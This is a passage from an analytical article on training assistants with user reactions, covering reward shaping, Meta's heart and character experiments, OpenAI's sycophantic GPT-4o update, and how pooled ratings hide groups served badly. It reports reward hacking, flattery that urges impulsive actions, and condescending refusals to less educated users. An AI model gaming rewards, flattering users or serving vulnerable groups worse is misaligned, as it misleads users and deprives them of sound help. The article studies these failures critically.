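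*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm and uses σ(*r* − *r*_ref), which always lies between 0 and 1. An answer that improves from 0 to 1 point above the reference gains 0.23 in reward, while one that improves from 5 to 6 points above gains only 0.004. The policy's early answers score close to the reference, where the curve is steepest, so it learns quickly at first and more slowly as its scores rise.

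The team trained a small Gemma model with PPO and had another AI model judge its answers against those from before this training. Without shaping, the reward kept rising, but the judge preferred the new answers only 0.1% of the time, after adjusting for length. With the sigmoid, it preferred them 71% of the time. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 using their running minimum and maximum reached 67%, and the log-sigmoid reached 48%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average failed completely, possibly because the limits rise along with the scores.

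Capping rewards can also help when a reward model guides an assistant's choice of words without any training. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), strong guidance with uncapped rewards produced answers that scored high but won or tied fewer than 40% of comparisons. Capping the rewards lowered the scores but improved the comparison results.

These findings are compatible with the evidence that training needs a large spread in reward, because the effect of a ceiling depends on where the curve flattens. The sigmoid of Fu and colleagues is steep around the answers that the policy currently gives and flat far above them, where a high score is more likely to be a mistake, so its ceiling limits the effect of such mistakes. Saturated ratings put the policy's ordinary answers on the flat part of the curve, which hides real differences before training has begun. The designer of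 a bounded reward also still has the original scores and can move the curve, whereas a company can't recover distinctions that its users couldn't express.

A predicted thumbs-up probability is also a sigmoid, but it is not centred on a reference answer. At a positive rate of 97%, its slope is 0.03, compared with 0.25 at the steepest point. A company could centre the curve by subtracting the log-odds of the old model's answer from those of the new model's answer to the same prompt. If the old answer has a 97% chance of a thumbs-up and the new one 98.5%, the reward then rises from 0.50 to 0.67 instead of from 0.970 to 0.985. Fu and colleagues also got better results with centred curves than with uncentred ones, though their experiments did not use user ratings. Shifting the curve also increases the effect of the predictor's errors on the reward, but the reward still cannot exceed 1.

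GRPO can partly undo such a bound. If all eight answers are far above the reference, their rewards may lie between 0.993 and 0.998, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these tiny differences back into full-sized advantages. This may be one reason Fu and colleagues saw a smaller benefit with GRPO than with PPO. Their own explanation is that bounded rewards mainly stabilise the separate network that PPO uses to estimate future reward, which GRPO lacks. A company that bounds its reward to prevent reward hacking should therefore consider dropping the division, or dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

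## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on user reactions

Between August 2022 and January 2023, the public exchanged more than 6 million messages with BlenderBot 3, Meta's research chatbot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used these conversations to test whether users' replies could improve a chatbot without anyone giving a rating. They tried several definitions of a good message, such as one that got any reply, a long reply, or a reply that sounded joyful, and trained a classifier for each. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible messages, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reply.

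The choice of signal made a large difference. When the classifier selected for replies of at least 20 words, paid judges preferred the new messages to the original chatbot's by 12 points. When it selected for any reply at all, the judges saw no improvement, and the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because people find it hard to ignore a provocation. Selecting for joyful replies cut the share from 17% to 8.5%, and the judges liked the results. Pang and colleagues did not test the new versions with users. Meta and OpenAI have since used reactions to train much larger products, and three of their accounts are detailed enough to show what changed.

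### Hearts on Meta AI

Before training on any reaction, Han and colleagues checked which ones correlated with new users staying. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down, they were 7% lower. They controlled for how many messages people sent on their first day. But the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users, because people who enjoy chatting with an AI may both give hearts and come back.

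Since only 0.1% of messages get a heart, a predictor trained on a random sample could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The team therefore assembled a million examples in which 10% of the answers had one. This upsampling gives the predictor more hearts to learn from, but it also makes every prediction too high. In real use the odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and in the training data they were 1 to 9. Upsampling multiplied the odds by 999/9, or 111, and dividing by the same number undoes it:

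true odds = predicted odds / 111

A prediction of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 111 after correction, a true probability of about 0.9%. A prediction of 10% becomes 0.1%, and one of 90% becomes 7.5%. The correction assumes that the team sampled at random both from answers with hearts and from answers without them, so that only the proportions of the two groups changed.

Dividing the odds by 111 never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a training method that only picks the best answer doesn't need this correction. But the correction can change which version has the higher average. Han and colleagues compared versions by their average uncorrected prediction, in which an answer at 90% counts nine times as much as one at 10%. After the correction, it should count 75 times as much. An uncorrected average could therefore underrate a version that gets most of its hearts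 from a few very popular answers. The correlation of 0.95 between the average predictions and live reaction rates suggests that this did little harm among the ten versions Meta compared.

Upsampling also moves the predictions away from zero. The same small shift in log-odds changes a prediction about 90 times as much at 10% as at 0.1%, which matters for training methods that depend on differences in reward.

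On new conversations, the predictor scored an answer with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation, since hearts are concentrated in conversations that involve bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing. The 0.95 correlation is better evidence that the predictor was scoring the answers themselves, because all ten versions answered the same prompts.

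The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three learned from a helpfulness score weighted 0.7 and a safety score weighted 0.3, both derived from annotators' judgements. They differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one that scored best.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
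|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average prediction, uncorrected | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The 95% interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%, and for the smaller one 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, so they are probably too narrow, and the smaller gain could be noise. The larger gain is convincing, but it amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. Users gave no heart to more than 99.8% of each version's answers, and because of the floor effect, the share of answers with hearts is a poor measure of whether the rest got better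 or worse.

Meta detected the drop in helpfulness only because it measured helpfulness separately. Han and colleagues describe losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no zero point. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret. The version with the highest weight on hearts scored 0.25 below the baseline, which means that annotators would prefer its answer to the baseline's about 44% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is 48%.

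Hearts may not be directly to blame for all of this loss. The team kept the amount of training roughly constant, so a larger weight on hearts left less training for helpfulness, and predicted hearts and helpfulness usually rose together. Meta could have separated the two explanations by training a fourth version with the same weight on an unrelated goal. Hearts conflict more directly with safety, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the predictor gave refusals low scores. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and the team relied on the safety score to counteract this.

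The most visible side effect of training on hearts was that the assistant tended to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often give one as they leave. Of the two versions trained on hearts, the one that weighted them more heavily sometimes ended consecutive replies with a goodbye when a user typed gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

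Farewells explain little of the gain. If a farewell doubles the chance of a heart, then raising the share of answers with a farewell from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the 28% gain probably came from tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by 2% at most.

The predictions stayed reasonably accurate even though the policy was now being trained to increase them. The average prediction rose by 18% and 33%, close to the measured gains given the margins of error. A better predictor might have learned that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation gets no hearts, but it would still have favoured warmth, because users gave hearts to it. The team found the predictor poor at telling factual answers from false ones and concluded that it was useful only for tone and style. They suggest rewarding hearts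 only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they haven't tested this.

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The overall rate therefore depends mainly on conversations where people tend to give hearts. If programmers almost never give one, an assistant could get much worse at programming without its overall rate visibly changing.

Because the three versions differed only in one weight, this experiment is the best evidence that training on user reactions can change how a deployed assistant behaves. Its main gap is that Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the warmer versions stayed longer, even though Meta chose hearts because they correlated with retention.

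### Version 12 of Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues, the Meta team working on AI characters, relied mainly on annotators but still got a misleading result from their reward model once. They developed 15 versions and compared each with its predecessor in two ways. Before release, they measured a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's answer. After release, they ran a week-long A/B test that measured the breadth of engagement (how regularly the average user engaged during the week) and its depth (how much users engaged if they engaged at all).

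Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations (70.7%), but breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
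| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The 95% interval for the fall in depth is −5.6% to −0.2%. This result could be chance, since the interval only narrowly excludes zero and there were two measures for each of eight public versions. The evidence is firmer that engagement did not measurably rise despite a large predicted improvement.

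Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, saying that training had pushed the policy towards answers to which the reward model gave high but unreliable scores. The low win rate on internal conversations, which staff and contractors had held with the characters, supports this explanation. So does the reward models' drop in accuracy on newer data. One trained on data up to October 2024 ranked only 51% of answer pairs correctly in the next batch of live annotator chats, where guessing would get 50%. Including the new batch in training raised accuracy on it to 63%.

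The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The published figures don't support that threshold well, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14, and less than 6 for the others in the table. Neither rule has much evidence behind it, because there has been only one failure.

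Version 12 is also weak evidence about user ratings, because the reward model behind these win rates had learned mainly from annotators' choices between answers. But predicted thumbs-ups would probably not have revealed the problem either. In a small study, their ranking of versions largely matched the reward model's, and they trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. The win rates were not saturated, since 70% is well below the maximum. Comparisons avoid the ceiling effect, but a company that trains hard enough on predicted comparisons can still get a high score without improving the product.

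### What thumbs rewarded in character chats

After version 12, Nie and colleagues kept predicted thumbs-ups out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose training examples. They had found several biases that a policy could exploit. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored long answers above useful questions. Many thumbs-ups also came at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, much like the hearts on Meta AI.

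The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings from the task alone. Suppose users give a thumbs-up 95% of the time in romantic role-play and 70% of the time for images, and each task supplies half of the ratings. A model that scored answers only by task would rank a random thumbs-up answer above a random thumbs-down answer 72% of the time, counting ties as half, and so would look fairly accurate without measuring quality.

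In reinforcement learning, such a model would be nearly useless for comparing answers to the same prompt, because the task is the same for all of them. The model does more harm when a company keeps only answers above a fixed score, because romantic role-play would pass the threshold more easily than images, and the next version would train on more of it. Setting a separate threshold for each task would avoid this.

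The annotators' reward model had a related problem that skewed the data in the same direction. When the team selected difficult prompts by looking for those whose answers had the lowest average scores, role-play and romance appeared four times as often as they should have. The model gave systematically lower scores to long conversations. Bradley-Terry training does not prevent this, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

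The team switched to selecting prompts whose answers varied most in score, which also give the policy the most to learn from. A penalty that applies to every answer in a long conversation lowers a prompt's average score but not its variance, so it no longer affects which prompts are selected. The method would still favour a task whose scores were more spread out for some unrelated reason. Nie and colleagues report no A/B test of this change on its own.

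The predictors also gave too much weight to whether the user had already seemed satisfied before the rated answer. A thumbs-up is hard to attribute to one answer, whereas annotators at least compare two answers that follow the same conversation. Han and colleagues had tested how much this pairing matters by discarding one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs. However, the labels still came from annotators comparing answers, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a user's mood.

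A habit can also grow during training without users rewarding it. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Copying is a less likely explanation for the farewells in Meta's experiment with hearts, because they became more common as the weight on hearts increased.

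Individual judgements are also noisy, which matters more for evaluation than for training. In another experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers. A reward model's accuracy against the choice of one randomly picked annotator was 59.0% both before and after training on these pairs. Its accuracy on pairs where all three agreed rose from 66.8% to 70.9%, so the training had worked, but single judgements were too noisy to show it. Training on single judgements worked just as well, raising accuracy on the agreed pairs to 71.0%. A user's thumbs-up is always a single judgement, so a company may be able to train a model on ratings that are too noisy to measure whether the training worked.

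### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. The company noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

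Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with employees, that engineers built many candidates for the update and tried the best few on users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found that it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to release HH, which had passed its tests and done well with users, despite the unease of a few experts.

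Saturation doesn't explain this mistake, because the A/B test detected a difference between the versions and OpenAI acted on it. Averaging is more plausible, and it could have misled the company in at least two ways. Most users may have liked HH while a minority strongly disliked it, or the same users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points to the second explanation, saying that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Yet users began complaining as soon as the update came out, which left them little time to tire of it.

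Rating one answer at a time may also have been the wrong way to measure users' reactions. A single compliment can seem deserved, but less so once a user has seen ChatGPT praise every idea, or has seen other people's screenshots of it doing so. When one user asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI has published no breakdown of the ratings by user or over time, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The complaints aren't enough to tell either, because they came from the most vocal users and may not reflect what most people thought.

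It is equally unclear how much the thumbs contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI investigated and concluded that the cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. But the version OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering, which suggests that the new signal was not the only cause. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version trained without it. A/B tests compare a candidate with the current version, so they can miss a fault that both share, as GG's flattery shows.

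### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment. It does not appear to have disclosed how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now have in training.

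According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company countered sycophancy directly by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If OpenAI measured sycophancy in the tests with the same grader it had used in training, some of the improvement may be specific to that grader. But Transluce, an outside AI lab, also found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged possible delusions less often and did less to make users dependent on it, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 report by The Wall Street Journal.

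Some users missed the old behaviour and found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back after some paying subscribers asked for it, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though The Decoder notes that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. A group that small barely changes an average over all users, however strongly its members feel.

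Pressure to please users has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal with either a more useful assistant or a more flattering one, and the number of active users doesn't show which it has built.

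OpenAI now checks for some harms directly in its live tests. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) also describes tests that used long conversations with simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test. OpenAI released it anyway because the live tests had shown no increase in undesirable answers in any of the three areas. It said it would investigate the discrepancy.

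As in April 2025, OpenAI trusted live results over a warning from another source. This time OpenAI counted bad answers instead of measuring whether users were pleased, which makes the live results much better evidence. Their remaining weakness is the floor effect. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a harmful answer, OpenAI would need about 4.3 million conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase.

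## How an average over users hides a failing group

GPT-4o's last users were too few to affect an average over all ChatGPT users much, and the same goes for any small group that an assistant serves badly. The pooled average *R* is a weighted sum of the positive rates in each segment:

*R* = Σ *w*_*g* · *R*_*g*

Here *R*_*g* is the positive rate in segment *g*, and *w*_*g* is that segment's share of all ratings. If the shares stay fixed, a change in one segment's positive rate changes the overall rate by that amount times the segment's share.

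Suppose 97% of ratings come from users who give a thumbs-up 96% of the time, and 3% come from a group that does so 40% of the time. The pooled average is 94.3%. The company then releases a version that raises the large group's positive rate to 97% and lowers the small group's to 20%. The average rises to 94.7%, because the large group's one-point gain adds 0.97 points and the small group's 20-point loss subtracts 0.6. The average would still rise if the small group's rate fell by 32 points, to 8%.

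If a million users give one rating each, the large group gives 9,700 more thumbs-up than before and the small group gives 6,000 fewer, for a net gain of 3,700. Every rating counts equally in that total, even though all the losses fall on the people the assistant already served worst, and a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a clumsy sentence.

A high average therefore guarantees a small group very little. If the group supplies a share *w* of the ratings, its positive rate is at least

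1 − (1 − *R*) / *w*

because in the worst case every thumbs-down comes from that group. For a group with 3% of the ratings, a pooled average of 97% is compatible with a positive rate of zero. At 98% the group's rate must be at least 33%, and at 99% at least 67%. The average would have to reach 99.7% to guarantee the group a positive rate of 90%.

### Who rates, and how often

The weights are shares of ratings, which can differ from shares of users or of answers. If a segment receives a share *n*_*g* of all answers and has a response rate of *q*_*g*, its weight is

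*w*_*g* = *n*_*g* · *q*_*g* / Σ *n*_*h* · *q*_*h*

where the sum runs over all segments *h*. If the small group in the example receives 3% of the answers but rates them a third as often as everyone else, its weight drops to about 1%.

| Response rate of the small group | Its weight | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else's | 3% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| A third of everyone else's | 1% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

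The company's starting score is now one point higher, although nobody is happier, and the harmful release looks twice as good. The average would still rise even if the small group's positive rate dropped from 40% to zero.

Badly served users may well rate less often, if only because some of them leave. Meanwhile, an enthusiast who rates thirty answers counts as much as thirty people who rate one each.

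A company that knows each segment's share of use can correct the weights by calculating each segment's positive rate and combining the rates in proportion to those shares. The corrected average is representative, but it can still hide a failing group. In the example, the correction restores the first row of the table, where the average still rises.

Reweighting also can't correct for uneven response rates within a group. If 40% of the small group is satisfied, but its dissatisfied members rate half as often as its satisfied ones, 57% of the group's ratings will be positive.

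### When every task improves and the average falls

The average can also mislead in the other direction. In this example, the new version is better at both kinds of task, and users respond by bringing it more of the hard ones:

| Tasks | Old version: share of ratings | Old version: positive rate | New version: share of ratings | New version: positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 50% | 97% |
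| Hard | 20% | 70% | 50% | 76% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 100% | 86.5% |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. It takes its name from Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The change in the average splits exactly into two parts:

Δ*R* = Σ *w̄*_*g* · Δ*R*_*g* + Σ *R̄*_*g* · Δ*w*_*g*

A bar marks the mean of a segment's old and new values. The first sum, +3.4 points, is the effect of better answers, and the second, −6.9 points, is the effect of the changed mix of tasks. Together they give the fall of 3.5 points. A company that looked only at the total might withdraw the new model even though its answers were better.

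Real assistants do worse on harder tasks, though the published gap is modest. According to Anthropic, Claude completes 66% of tasks that require a college degree and 70% of those that require less than a high school education. If a tenth of all use shifted from the easier tasks to the harder ones, the success rate would fall by only 0.4 points, and a small improvement in the model would offset that. A shift toward longer tasks could matter more, since Anthropic's *Economic Research* also reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person more time. Both findings are about task success, and user ratings may not follow it closely.

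Growth also changes the mix of users. Anthropic (2026) found that the most experienced Claude users bring it more advanced work and tend to have more success. Many new users joining could therefore lower the average without anyone's results getting worse.

The same effect in reverse may partly explain the rise in Claude's monthly positive rate. If programmers are harder to please than other users, the average would have risen as the share of conversations about software development fell, even if the model hadn't changed. Anyone with the monthly rates for each topic could use the formula to calculate how much of the rise came from the changing mix of topics.

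An A/B test prevents much of this, since both versions start with the same mix of users. But a version can change its mix during the test if it attracts harder requests or drives some users away. Weighting both versions' ratings by each task category's share of requests before the test helps, as long as the requests within each category stay about equally hard.

An overall score can also hide a loss in one part of the data even when the mix of data stays the same. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments that trained language models to be fairer on one attribute and checked whether they became less fair on others. The combined results showed no such harm, but on ambiguous cases alone, the models had become significantly less fair on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

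### The small reward for fixing the problem

In the first example, raising the 3% group's thumbs-up rate to 96% would raise the pooled average by only 1.7 points, while halving the thumbs-down rate in the large group would raise it by 1.9. A team trying to raise the average would therefore gain more by improving answers for the group that is already mostly satisfied. With the average at 94.3%, the team might also assume that the remaining 5.7% of ratings come from accidental clicks and impossible requests, and never check which users gave them.

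An A/B test with about 2,600 ratings per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.7-point gain from a complete repair, so noise is not the main obstacle to seeing one. Partial repairs are much harder to see. If an update raised the small group's positive rate from 40% to 50%, the average would rise by 0.3 points, and the company would need about 91,000 ratings per version to detect it. If the company looked at the group separately, it would need about 390 of the group's own ratings per version, which it would get from about 13,000 ratings per version across all users.

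The problem is easier to see in the thumbs-down ratings than in the average. Before the harmful release, the small group gives 3% of all ratings but 32% of the thumbs-down ratings. After the release, its share of the thumbs-down ratings rises to 45%, even though the average has gone up. A company can see this only if it already knows which group to look at. Searching for unknown groups creates statistical problems, which a later section covers.

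### Groups that prefer different models

Two groups can rate an assistant differently because they want different things, or because one of them gets worse answers. A company can respond to a difference in taste by offering a choice of styles, but that won't fix worse answers. In principle, the company can tell the two causes apart by having members of each group rate the answers that the other group received. If one group rates the same answers lower than the other does, taste is the likely explanation. If both groups give lower ratings to the answers that one group received, those answers are probably worse.

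Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has gathered evidence that tastes differ. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the company's HUMAINE framework, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked the better model, or called a tie, on four qualities and overall. The team recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and collected roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons from each group.

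To separate the three influences, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. For a given participant, the advantage of model A over model B is

(θ_A − θ_B) + (*u*_A − *u*_B) / √3

where θ is a model's overall score and *u* is the sum of three adjustments, one each for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. Estimating all the adjustments together keeps a preference common among young people from looking like a preference of the party that young people tend to support. The team then weighted the groups by their size in the census, so that the final ranking reflects the population rather than the sample.

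Age affected rankings the most: on average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people. A rank can change by several places when scores are close, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of 2.8 places may reflect a small difference in preference. But this applies to all three traits, so it doesn't explain why age stood out.

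These results look mostly like differences in taste. In a later review of the transcripts, GPT-4.1 classified 92.6% of the conversations as having achieved their purpose, so most participants were probably choosing between two answers that worked. But that figure is also a pooled average, and it could hide a group whose conversations often failed.

HUMAINE could also miss a failing group because Petrova and colleagues did not sort participants by education, income or gender. Their formula also adds up separate adjustments and has no term for combinations, so a problem that affected only, say, older Black users would be spread across the adjustments for age and ethnicity.

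Frequent ties also made the ratings of trust, ethics and safety less informative. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on that question, but in only 10% of their overall verdicts. Many people chatted about subjects like sport or cooking, which seldom show whether a model is safe. The question would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a model was unsafe for one group.

Older participants also declared more ties. When judging how well the models did the task, the youngest participants declared ties 32% of the time and the oldest 39%. Leaving out ties, as some researchers recommend for ranking models, would reduce older people's weight on that question by about a tenth.

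Language may divide users more than age does. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages. When they ranked the models separately for each language family, the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of those five, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. They conclude that the overall ranking mixes internally consistent groups whose preferences conflict.

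Two parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, each offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. The same share would cancel if there were no groups and the better model won 64% of the time. They also show that a ranking fitted to one language predicts votes in that language much more confidently than the overall ranking does. But they tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models, so a ranking could match those votes closely by chance. Random groups of votes produced less distinct rankings, but that is evidence against this explanation only if those groups were equally small.

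Votes grouped by language also don't separate users' taste from how well a model works in their language, because a vote records only which model the user preferred. Arabic speakers who vote against Grok 4 may dislike its style, or Grok 4 may write poor Arabic.

### Groups that get worse answers

To establish a failure of service, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on what users like, such as whether an answer is correct. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions after a short biography of an invented user. They varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography. In one experiment, the models answered this share of 1,000 science exam questions correctly:

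| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy dropped sharply only when the user was both Iranian and less educated, and separate averages for each trait would understate that drop. If such users asked 3% of the questions, the 26-point drop would lower Claude's overall accuracy from 95.6% to 94.8%. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison, though its accuracy fell by two or three points with other biographies of less educated users. Llama did about as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so adding any biography seems to have lowered its accuracy.

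Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often, declining to answer 10.9% of the time across both sets of questions in the study, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography and 3–4% for the other users. In one case it would not say when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, a question it answered correctly for others. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users.

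These models are several generations old, and real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies, most of them written by an AI model, exaggerate stereotypes. The study shows that a large gap between groups is possible, but doesn't measure how many real users it affected.

Later experiments had mixed results. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as race and politics. Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to do the task 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a white man. The gap shrank to 0.6 points when only the dialect of the request hinted at the user's background. The other model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused anyone.

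Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to explicit mentions of identity. But only 38 of the 1,743 failures they counted were policy refusals. In the rest, Gemma's output was typically a request for the full prompt or another response that avoided the task, which looks more like an error in processing the prompt than safety behavior. Such errors alone don't explain why changing one word in the user's description made these failures more common. Whatever the cause, a user who has to ask again gets worse service.

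*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports no refusals when models gave career advice to users who stated their age, gender or nationality. The test used 30 prompts for each of eight identities, so it could easily have missed a refusal rate of several percent for any one of them, and models are unlikely to refuse requests for career advice anyway. The answers did differ in tone and in how much they hedged. Such differences are hard to classify because readers may disagree about whether a hedge is helpful or evasive.

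Most users reveal their background only through how they write and what they write about. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people whose backgrounds were known. They followed each conversation with a question whose answer should not depend on who asks, such as whether a symptom calls for medical attention. In some of the five fields they tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave significantly different answers to Black and white users on over half the questions.

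For gender and ethnicity, the average shifts on yes-or-no questions were small, within about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" by at most 2.5 points. With thousands of conversations per question, even a slight shift becomes statistically significant. The groups may also have talked about different subjects before the test question, so the topic could have caused the shifts rather than the way people write. Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so their results don't show which group got the worse advice.

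The broadest recent test concerns people who write imperfect English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used real requests in Chinese, most of them for help with writing. An AI model translated each one into English several times, with controlled weaknesses in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics such as spelling. Thirty-four open models answered the English requests, and an AI judge scored the answers on a five-point scale, using a good translation of the original request as its reference.

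Each step up a four-level fluency scale raised the score by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the aspect of fluency. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effects are linear, going from the lowest to the highest level on the aspect with the largest effect raises the score about as much as making the model a hundred times larger. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to reproduce weak organisation and limited vocabulary.

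Part of this gap isn't the assistant's fault. A request with weak content is vague or lacks detail, and no assistant can supply details the user left out. But mechanics also had one of the larger effects, and a misspelt request usually contains the same information as a correct one. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55).

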